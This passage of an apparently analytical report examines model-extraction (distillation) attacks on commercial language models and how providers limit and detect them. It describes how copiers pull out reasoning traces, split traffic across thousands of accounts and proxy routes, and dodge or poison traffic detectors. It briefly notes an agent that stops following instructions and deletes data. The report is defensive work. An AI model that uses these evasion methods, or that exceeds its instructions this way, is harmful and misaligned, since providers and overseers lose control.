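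Companies that build software agents need complete tool calls because their programs have to execute them. A provider therefore can't summarise a tool call as it can an explanation, but it can check that the call contains nothing else. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI now scans the contents of tool calls for leaked reasoning before returning them.

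A copier can ask the teacher which of two answers is better, or ask it to mark a single answer. These grades are easy to underestimate because each may be only one word, with no more information than a label. But the copier can submit the student's own attempts, so each grade applies directly to something the student is currently getting right or wrong. The copier can then use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

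CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by an American security think tank, explains when grading answers requires a strong teacher model. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether someone has translated a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking any features takes a highly capable model. The report also describes copiers using a stronger model to clean their training data, for which they need only its verdict on what to keep. If they also ask for reasons, the model's explanation reveals how it detects errors and its criteria for good work.

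Many ordinary customers need grades too. A company may use a strong model to check its support chatbot's replies, and researchers routinely use models to mark test answers. These uses differ from extraction mostly in what the customer does with the grades afterwards, which the provider doesn't see. Semafor reports that OpenAI looks for users who score model responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, all of which it treats as warning signs of distillation.

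### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace records how the model worked towards its answer, including the approaches it abandoned and the checks it made. The finished answer leaves most of this out. A student model trained on traces can learn the steps directly instead of inferring them from the answer, which is why the Frontier Model Forum considers reasoning extraction one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

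O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, not just a summary, to follow what an autonomous system is doing. A reasoning trace isn't always faithful, but it often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone who sees it in time can step in before the agent deletes something. A summary may leave out the sentence that would have warned them.

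A study OpenAI published in November 2026 tested how much a copier loses when a provider hides the reasoning trace. The teacher was one of OpenAI's most capable models, working on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. The two students started as the same pretrained model. One trained on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool-use records that customers normally see. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Both learned to imitate the examples through supervised fine-tuning, then went through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

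The researchers then gave both students two cybersecurity tests, under different limits on how much text they could write per problem. The largest limit was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count. The scores below, in percent, are from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study.

| Stage of training | Limit at test time | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
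|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Largest | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | Largest | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | Largest | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | Largest | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

With the largest limit, the student trained on exact traces did better than the other student on both tests at both stages. With smaller limits, it did worse after reinforcement learning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports the same pattern, with exact traces usually helping after the first stage but helping only at the highest limit tested after the second. The student trained on exact traces may have learned to reason at length and run out of space, but a single reversal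 in one pair of students could have other causes.

OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit how much capability a copier gains. The figures support this for a copier who can afford long computations, and people would pay for those in hard cybersecurity work. But the figures also suggest that the protection is only partial. After a modest amount of reinforcement learning, the student that had seen only summaries scored 26.2 and 30.6, well above the 20.3 and 13.3 that the other student had reached through fine-tuning on exact traces.

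OpenAI ran the study itself and has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning. It used one student model and one training recipe in one field, and says it will test others. Applying the result to law or mathematics would require more evidence.

Hiding a reasoning trace also doesn't protect it if someone can recover it. Some hidden reasoning was recoverable through APIs in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported fixes.

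Providers can also alter a reasoning trace before returning it, to make it less useful for training another model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the trace strongly hindered distillation, while the original model's performance held steady or improved. Rewriting can also embed a watermark that is later detectable in the student model. A rewritten trace might suit a customer who wants a readable explanation, but it is less suitable for someone investigating why an agent went wrong, who needs to know what the model originally wrote.

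### Return, restrict, summarise or withhold

The table ranks the outputs from least to most valuable to someone who wants to copy a language model's capabilities. The ends of the ranking are more certain than the middle, since nobody appears to have tested all seven outputs on the same student model. Someone who wants the model's parameters would find the numerical scores most valuable.

| Output | What it adds for a student | Who needs it | A reasonable default |
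|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | One decision | Almost all users of a classifier | Return it |
| Confidence score | Distance from the boundary | Customers who refer doubtful cases to a person | Round it, and restrict exact values to verified customers |
| Log-probabilities | The alternatives at each token | Researchers, developers who build classifiers | Return a few at most, or restrict them to verified customers |
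| Text | Style, facts and methods | Everyone | Return it |
| Tool calls | How to carry out a long task | Companies that build agents | Return them in full, after checking for leaked reasoning |
| Grades | Feedback on the student's own mistakes | Evaluators, quality-control teams | Return them, and restrict bulk grading to verified customers |
| Reasoning traces | The steps that lead to an answer | Auditors, operators of autonomous agents | Summarise them, and withhold the exact text from unverified customers |

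These defaults suit a provider whose model is worth copying. A provider that sells a small classifier for a common task could return exact scores to everyone, because a rival could cheaply train its own.

Grades are the hardest case to control by technical means, because a grade is just more text and refusing to give any would disrupt a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI has turned to its contract instead. According to 日本時事新聞, its revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use its models to grade, rank or select data for building a competing model. This also applies to people who do the work for someone else and never train a model themselves. The ban gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but OpenAI still has to recognise the activity from the traffic.

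## How much one actor can send through an API

Providers can limit how much each account sends, which is r in the formula H = N × r × T. The campaigns that AI developers disclosed in 2026 relied mainly on using many accounts, which raises N.

### Limits on each account

A rate limit caps how much an account may use in a short period, typically a minute. Providers usually count both requests and tokens, and the customer has to stop on reaching either limit. The main purpose is to keep one customer's burst of traffic from slowing the service for everyone else. A limit set for that purpose can still allow a lot of copying, because a copier's program can keep sending requests all night.

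Suppose a provider allows each account 50 requests and 40,000 output tokens a minute (both figures are invented). Someone collecting ordinary answers of 500 tokens reaches the request limit first and can get 72,000 answers a day. With reasoning answers of 5,000 tokens, the token limit allows only eight a minute, or 11,520 a day. Token limits therefore slow someone copying a model through long answers much more than someone who needs only labels or grades.

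A spending cap works over a longer period, often a month. At the price assumed earlier, $10 per million output tokens, a $100 cap allows 20,000 ordinary answers or 2,000 with reasoning. That would cover the 1,000 examples used to train s1, but not the 59,000 its researchers collected first. The rate limit alone would allow 2,000 reasoning answers in just over four hours, so in this example the spending cap is far more restrictive. Providers commonly raise both limits for customers with a good payment record, so an established business account may be able to send far more than a new one.

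Price limits how much a copier queries only if each query costs money. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so extra queries are free until they use up their allowance. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Fraud weakens the limit further, since the copier may be spending someone else's money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, lists legitimate customers among the victims of the networks that supply copiers with access.

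### Limits on the number of accounts

Suppose an actor wants 600,000 reasoning answers, about the number in DeepSeek's distillation set, within a month. Under the $100 cap per account, it needs 300 accounts, each sending about 67 requests a day. The answers cost $30,000 no matter how many accounts the actor uses. The provider's rules affect only what the actor spends on the accounts themselves, assumed here for illustration to be $20 each.

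| Provider's rule | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Total, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 cap, $20 per account | 300 | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| $50 cap, $20 per account | 600 | $12,000 | $42,000 |
| $100 cap, stricter checks make each account cost $500 | 300 | $150,000 | $180,000 |

Halving the cap raises the copier's bill by a sixth and restricts every honest customer who spends more than $50. Making accounts harder to acquire multiplies the bill by five, but honest customers must also pass the stricter checks, and some will choose a competitor.

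An identity check makes a banned account harder to replace, because it ties the account to a person or company that the provider can refuse to serve again. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. The check is less effective against an intermediary who passes it and then serves other people. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. A purely commercial reseller might offer the same range, because its customers can already get Chinese models directly.

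Customers can evade regional restrictions because a provider often has to infer their location from a network address, which may belong to an intermediary's server. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But in one campaign that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

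A regional restriction may also help resellers. Some proxy networks sell access to ordinary users in unsupported regions and save their conversations to sell to AI developers. These users provide income, and their genuine requests make a copier's queries harder to spot.

After Anthropic banned accounts, replacements appeared within hours, according to Just Security, a US law and policy site. OKDiario reports that OpenAI acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it links to copying campaigns. Some of these accounts may belong to the same actors returning week after week.

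### Routes to the same model

A popular closed model is usually available through several routes, and a limit on the developer's own API covers only one of them. Contracts differ, so the table shows what a developer can typically see.

| Route | How the queries arrive | What the developer can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Directly from the customer's program | Account, payment details, network address, timing and usually content | Which accounts belong to the same actor |
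| Subscription | Through an app or coding tool | Much the same, plus use of the monthly allowance | How many people share a login |
| Cloud platform | Through a company that sells the model with its other services | Whatever the platform passes on | The customer's identity, billing records and sometimes content |
| Aggregator | Through a service that offers many developers' models | The aggregator's account and the requests | The person or company behind each request |
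| Reseller | Through accounts that the reseller controls | What look like separate customers | The reseller and its customers |
| Another AI company | As requests forwarded from that company's users | Varied, genuine requests | Who forwards them and keeps the answers |
| Purchased transcripts | No new queries | The original user's traffic | The sale |

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. This can be a normal part of the service, and one that many customers value, but the developer sees one large customer where there may be thousands. The agencies also describe copiers whose systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, so T for these copiers ends only when every route is closed.

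A cloud platform may have records that the developer needs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI worked with outside providers to stop accounts that sent traffic through those providers' services. OpenAI also plans to give partner-hosted models the same protections as its own tools, which implies that some of those models lacked them at the time.

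Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts and answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to a life-sciences platform in an unsupported region, but found that the platform's users still reached its models through partners with such contracts. That case involved biological research, not distillation, but the same arrangement would make a copying campaign difficult to investigate afterwards.

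Forwarded requests are especially hard to distinguish from normal use because they come from people doing real work. Anthropic says Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers believed they were using Kimi. One was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted training data from them. Anthropic also says DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users of coding tools.

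Anthropic says Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, served customers with its own MiMo models and later replayed their conversations to Claude to produce training data. Most of that traffic began near the end of a free trial of a new MiMo model. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have launched the trial to attract developers whose sessions it could use, although companies also offer free trials to win customers.

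A company can avoid query limits altogether by buying transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The original users may each have stayed well within their limits, leaving the provider with nothing unusual to block.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

The counts below come from the developers whose models the copiers targeted. Tom's Hardware and The Tribune reported the counts for OpenAI. Each average is the number of requests divided by the number of accounts.

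| Disclosure and period covered | Target | Accounts | Requests | Average per account | Named actor and stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026; no period given | Claude | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges | 667 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax; network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and some confirmation from other companies |
| Anthropic, September 2026; ten days | Claude, mostly Opus | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 forwarded requests | 56 | Moonshot; "high confidence", few details of method |
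| Anthropic, September 2026; May to July | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million exchanges, nearly 3 million a day at the peak | 857 a day at the peak | Alibaba; same level of detail |
| Anthropic, September 2026; 14 days in July | Claude Opus | No figure | Over 12.1 million exchanges | No figure | DeepSeek; same level of detail |
| Anthropic, September 2026; 17 days in June and July | Claude, including Opus 4.8 | 273 in one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million exchanges | No figure for the whole period | Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai; same level of detail |
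| Anthropic, September 2026; 20 days in March and April | Claude | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 exchanges | 267 | Xiaomi; same level of detail |
| OpenAI, September 2026; 24 and 25 July | OpenAI models, unnamed | Over 4,000 users, in a wider cluster of over 15,000 | 16,000 requests | 4 | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster only; no hard evidence published |

The joint US advisory also lists several versions of Google's Gemini among the targets, but without request counts for comparison.

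The averages help explain why a campaign can go unnoticed. In the ten-day Moonshot case, each account sent an average of fewer than six requests a day, about as many as an office worker might send in a morning. The users in the OpenAI case sent an average of two matching requests a day. Even Alibaba's average of 857 a day could look normal for an automated business service. Coding agents also generate many requests, because the model has to decide what to do after each tool call.

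Lower limits per account would have had little effect. If Anthropic had restricted every account to 500 requests a day, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts could still have sent 1.75 million a day, and with 6,000 accounts Alibaba could have returned to 3 million. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts in one group and quickly moved its traffic to a second group when Anthropic banned the first. A limit of ten requests a day would have made Claude unusable for many paying customers, but accounts in the Moonshot case averaged fewer than that.

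Averages can also hide large differences between accounts. In the February disclosure, over 150,000 exchanges came from DeepSeek, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 13 million from MiniMax. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, each sent more than 3,400 exchanges on average, at least five times the overall average. Anthropic also counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days through the system that Zhipu used to clean reasoning traces. If all of them came from the 273 accounts, each sent an average of about 282 a day.

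### What the counts can and can't tell a provider

Anthropic mostly counts exchanges, each a prompt and an answer. A single programming task may involve dozens of exchanges, so 16 million exchanges are not 16 million separate training examples. OpenAI counted requests that matched an extraction pattern, and the same users may also have sent requests that didn't match it. Some of the 300,000 requests in the Moonshot case may only have served customers, since Anthropic is sure only that Moonshot kept a portion of the exchanges.

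Some exchanges added no new examples to the copier's dataset. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and says that Zhipu used most of them to clean data it had already collected. Cleaning can still improve a student model, but counting each of these exchanges in H as a new answer would overstate the size of the dataset.

Attempts may also fail. OpenAI's count covers attempts that were "not necessarily successful", as Tom's Hardware notes, and the company gave no success rate. Anthropic describes an unnamed lab that tested over 12,000 requests designed to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, but the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Judging that campaign by the test's failure rate would have underestimated it.

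The accounts may not belong to a single actor. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy networks serve several companies. Adding the companies' account totals together could therefore count some accounts twice. OpenAI does not know whether all the operators it observed in July were working together, so the 15,000 users in its wider cluster may belong to several campaigns.

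Even with these uncertainties, the largest campaigns probably collected enough answers to be useful. At nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have collected 800,000 samples, the size of DeepSeek's distillation set, in about six and a half hours if every exchange had produced a usable sample. If only one in twenty had, it would have taken a little over five days. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring substantial gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it does not say how many fewer.

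The later figures are also much higher than those from February. The February disclosure listed over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek and over 3.4 million for Moonshot. The later counts were over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days and over 23 million for Moonshot between May and July. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because a provider can count only the campaigns it has found. The February disclosure doesn't state how long each campaign lasted, so the daily rates can't be properly compared.

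### The joint US advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation that accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

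The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek are the most detailed. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3, and that its published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data from those models. They date Alibaba's and MiniMax's activity to late 2025, and StepFun's to late 2025 through early 2026. They also say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

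The agencies say DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the full list can't be accurate for the original R1.

The agencies also conclude, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than an addition to it. Heavy use of American models suggests that the companies found the answers valuable. But the agencies would also need to know how much the companies gained from their own data, research and computing power to show that distillation mattered more than everything else they did.

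The advisory and Anthropic's September report both name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies also name StepFun, while Anthropic adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. This overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been fully independent. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation, and both compete with the companies they accuse.

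### Denials and missing evidence

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot's denial concerned only Kimi K3, came before the September disclosures, and doesn't address Anthropic's later claim that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

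eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded a day after the joint advisory's release, saying the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and describing distillation as a common, neutral technique. Anthropic and the US agencies object to the lack of permission and the fraudulent accounts, but don't dispute that description of distillation.

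Anthropic explained its attributions most fully in February. It said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. One would expect such evidence if the attributions were right, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records.

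Outsiders can check less of the September disclosures. Anthropic published domain names and a network address that other companies could use to look for a network of fake dating apps, but it published none for the distillation cases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users were connected to those people. Independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several providers' models in early July, which supports the claim that such attacks were possible but doesn't help identify who carried them out.

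Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish complete logs, which would contain private customer conversations and could show copiers which details gave them away. An independent auditor could examine the logs in confidence and check whether the accounts were connected. But the provider's records wouldn't show how many of the answers a company suspected of copying used for training, or how much its models improved as a result.

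## What traffic monitoring catches and misses

Every query gives the provider data, including its text, the account that sent it, the time, the network address and the payment details. Monitoring means searching this data for signs of extraction early enough to act on them. A provider can search at four levels, each requiring different data.

| Level | What may give a copier away | Data the provider needs | What it tends to miss |
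|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | An open request for hidden reasoning | Only the request itself | Ordinary questions sent in order to copy the model |
| One account over time | Unusual volume, or an unusual mix of questions | The account's past queries, or a summary of them | Accounts that send very little |
| Linked accounts | Shared payment details, addresses or timing, or the same prompts in many accounts | Registration, payment and network records, plus queries | Accounts with no visible connection |
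| Several providers | The same actor at more than one company | Records that companies can exchange | Whatever companies can't or won't share |

### Single queries

A filter that checks each request as it arrives can stop the model from answering a copier when the attempt to copy is recognizable from that request alone. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the joint US advisory accuses DeepSeek of prompting models to narrate their internal reasoning, and a provider can refuse such requests.

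Most extraction queries don't stand out like this. Liu and colleagues tested their own traffic detector against older methods, including two that judge queries one at a time. One of these, DATE, learns what ordinary text looks like and scores how far each query departs from it. The other, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a query lies from the centre of the ordinary ones, allowing for how widely those spread. DATE would rate a random extraction query as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Mahalanobis distance would do so 70.1 percent of the time.

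Both had done much better in their original tests, at 69.7 to 95.9 percent for DATE and 97.6 to 99.8 percent for Mahalanobis distance. In those tests, they had to find text on the wrong subject or requests that a service wasn't built to handle, whereas a copier's question about a medical condition is on the right subject and is one the service was built to handle.

SAME, a 2024 detector for image classifiers, also judges each query separately. It tries to reconstruct the submitted image and uses the result to decide whether the image resembles the service's usual inputs. It needs no record of a customer's earlier queries, so it suits providers that keep few logs. But it assumes that copiers send unusual images, and the most successful copiers in experiments by Shafran and colleagues had images from the same source as the target's training data.

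### One account over time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed watching the whole series of queries from an account. For each new query, the detector finds the most similar earlier one and measures the distance between them. It assumes that an ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, and it raises an alarm when an account's distances no longer fit that curve. Many copiers at the time made artificial queries by slightly altering images they had already sent, which produced too many distances of about the same size.

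Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack with no false positives, but that success depended on how those attacks generated their queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA assumes that a malicious account sends queries from clearly different distributions, so it works against artificial queries but is insensitive to Knockoff Nets, in which the copier sends natural photographs. The researchers showed this by sending pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. They had a reason to look for weaknesses in PRADA because they were promoting a rival defence, but PRADA did even worse when Liu and colleagues tried it on text, flagging 51.6 percent of ordinary users' query streams and only 49.0 percent of copiers'.

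SEAT, which looks for accounts that send many similar pairs of images, had the same problem. In its original tests, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of ordinary accounts. On text, it flagged 14.3 percent of ordinary accounts and 15.0 percent of copiers' accounts. A provider of language models therefore can't rely on the published results of either detector.

### Comparing windows of traffic

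The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 ignores the order of the queries and the distances between neighbours. It asks whether a batch of queries, taken as a whole, differs from the traffic the service normally receives. The batch, or window, can come from one account, a group of accounts or the entire service. The detector works in four steps:

1. A small language model turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
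2. The detector collects a window of queries, normally 1,500.
3. It draws 20 samples of the same size from past ordinary traffic, measures how much the window differs from each, and averages the results into a score.
4. It flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the provider compares pairs of ordinary samples 1,000 times and takes the value that 95 percent of the comparisons fall below.

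The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar queries are within each batch with how similar they are across the two:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the ordinary sample − 2 × average similarity between them

For example, if the two averages within the batches are 0.62 and 0.60 and the average between the batches is 0.55 (invented figures), the result is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If the window held only ordinary traffic, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero.

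The provider can set the threshold without examples of extraction, which is useful because it rarely knows what the next copier will ask. In the main test, a threshold at the 95th percentile flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary windows, not the 5 percent one might expect, probably because averaging over 20 samples removes much of the chance variation. With only one sample, the rate rose to 5.3 percent.

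Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairings of ordinary queries with extraction queries based on four published methods. One method generates medical questions, which the researchers paired with medical conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. Another wraps reading-comprehension questions in a template, and they paired these with the same kind of questions without the template. The other two derive their queries from Wikipedia text, and the researchers paired those queries with ordinary ones from datasets such as film reviews and news articles. They then mixed the two kinds of query in different proportions. They also adapted several older detection methods to work with embeddings and ran them on the same windows.

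| Method | Ordinary windows flagged | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | All extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

Mahalanobis distance did best when only 5 percent of the queries were for extraction, but it also flagged one in seven ordinary windows. At that rate, a provider with thousands of windows a day would get so many false alerts that it would soon stop reading them.

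The monitoring takes modest computing time. On one of the pairings, the researchers' program took 395.7 seconds to process 300 windows, including the time to set the threshold. At that speed, checking ten million queries a day would take about two and a half hours.

### Where the window detector weakens

The main difficulty is that ordinary traffic dilutes extraction queries. The detector missed 41 percent of windows in which 5 percent of the queries, or 75 of 1,500, were extraction. The invented copier from the start of this report, at 0.4 percent of traffic, would contribute only six queries per window, far fewer than in any window the researchers tested, so checking all the traffic together would probably miss it.

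Checking each account separately would probably catch the copier. In a further test on five of the pairings, the detector caught windows made up entirely of extraction queries almost every time, even when they held only 100 queries. Each of the copier's accounts sends 2,000 queries a day, so it fills a window of that size in 72 minutes. Small windows work poorly, however, when extraction queries are mixed with others. When 10 percent of the queries were extraction, the detector caught 93.6 percent of windows of 1,500 queries but only 4.8 percent of windows of 100.

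The stored sample of ordinary traffic can also contain extraction queries that nobody noticed. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding some deliberately.

| Extraction queries in the "ordinary" sample | Ordinary windows flagged | 5% extraction windows flagged | 10% extraction windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1 percent | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5 percent | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
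| 10 percent | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

If 5 percent of the reference sample comes from copiers, a window with 5 percent extraction looks normal to the detector and a window with none looks unusual. The US agencies date the earliest extraction campaigns to late 2024, so a provider that treats all its past traffic as ordinary may have included some of them in its reference sample. It could build the sample from customers it knows well instead, but those customers may not be typical.

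Ordinary traffic also changes, such as when a school term starts, a new coding tool becomes popular, or the provider releases a model that reads images. A threshold set before the change may raise false alarms. Updating the reference sample solves this, but it can also cause a slow extraction campaign's queries to be counted as normal traffic. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend controlled updates and regular checks against recent traffic.

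The researchers also simulated copiers who chose their queries to look more ordinary. With 5 percent extraction, detection fell from 84 percent to 70 or 78 percent, depending on the copier's approach. But the student model's accuracy on film reviews also fell, from 76 percent to 67 percent. Monitoring can therefore hinder copiers it doesn't catch, by pushing them towards less useful queries. The test covered one task and two simulated copiers, and Liu and colleagues expect that more determined copiers could do better.

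These tests probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The ordinary traffic in each pairing came from a single dataset, such as film reviews, so Wikipedia text stood out against a fairly uniform background. A general chatbot receives recipes, homework, legal drafts and computer code in dozens of languages. The researchers also tested stored queries offline and did not cover tool use or long conversations, which make up much of the traffic in the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

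### Linked accounts

Some accounts send too few queries to be tested individually. In the case Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, the average account made 56 requests in ten days, too few to fill even a window of 100. If the provider can tell that the accounts belong together, it can pool their queries and test them together.

The grouping of accounts doesn't have to be precise. Going by the main results, the detector should still flag most windows of 1,500 queries when only one query in ten is an extraction query. But an alarm shows only that some accounts in the group are probably copying the model. If the provider bans the whole group, most of the customers it removes may be innocent.

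Providers link accounts mainly by how customers behave and pay. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching the ratio of usage to subscriptions, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and consumer accounts with the throughput of a large company. CyberInsider, a security news site, lists further indicators from the advisory, including round-the-clock automated activity and coordinated behaviour across access routes. SecureWorld adds accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic. Each of these can have an innocent explanation.

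| Indicator in the advisory | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| New account uses its full allowance at once | A company has moved its software from another provider |
| Activity around the clock | A customer-support system, or a scheduled job |
| One account at many network addresses | Staff who travel or work from home |
| Many accounts with similar registration and payment details | Employees who share a company card |
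| Frequent switching between models | A developer comparing prices and quality |
| Very many queries on one topic | A firm that sells tax or medical software |
| Heavy use of a consumer subscription | An enthusiast running a coding agent all day |

Two accounts at the same network address may belong to strangers who use the same mobile network. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, explains that internet providers often place whole groups of subscribers behind one address. It estimates how many people share an address by counting the different browser descriptions in traffic from that address. The estimate is imperfect because one person may use several browsers and several people may have identical ones.

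Combinations of indicators are more informative than single ones. Forty accounts that opened in the same week, paid with related cards, work the same hours and send variations of one prompt are unlikely to belong to unrelated users. Anthropic reports that the campaigns it disclosed in February differed from normal use in the volume, structure and focus of their prompts. A provider has to record query text as well as payments and addresses to see both the pattern in the prompts and the links between the accounts.

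### Several providers together

Because copiers can split a campaign among companies, the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. Two companies that each find a suspicious group of accounts, but can't tell whether it is part of a campaign, might discover that both groups used the same payment cards.

SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established way to share this information, and that the agencies did not say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would need. Companies could start by sharing details such as domain names and network addresses from confirmed cases, which reveal less about ordinary customers than full account records do.

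Sharing reports can also spread mistakes. If one company blocks a customer in error and three others follow, the customer loses all four suppliers. Four companies agreeing also looks like strong evidence, although only one investigated. A company that receives a report would do better to treat it as a reason to check its own records.

### How many flags are right

Even a detector that rarely flags honest accounts can be wrong in about half of its alerts, because honest accounts vastly outnumber copiers' accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to an extraction campaign, and its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 9,000 of the campaign's accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only 47 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

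The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate and the size of the campaign. Every row below uses 10 million accounts and a 90 percent detection rate.

| Campaign accounts | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 9,000 | 29,970 | 23% |
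| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

The 0.3 percent row uses the rate that Liu and colleagues measured. They measured it on windows of traffic, so it may not apply to accounts, but it shows that a rate that looks excellent in a research paper can still be too high for automatic bans. Proving that a detector reaches 0.01 percent is also hard. Their main test used 2,100 ordinary windows, so 0.3 percent amounts to about six false alarms. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size could not rule out a true rate of 0.1 percent.

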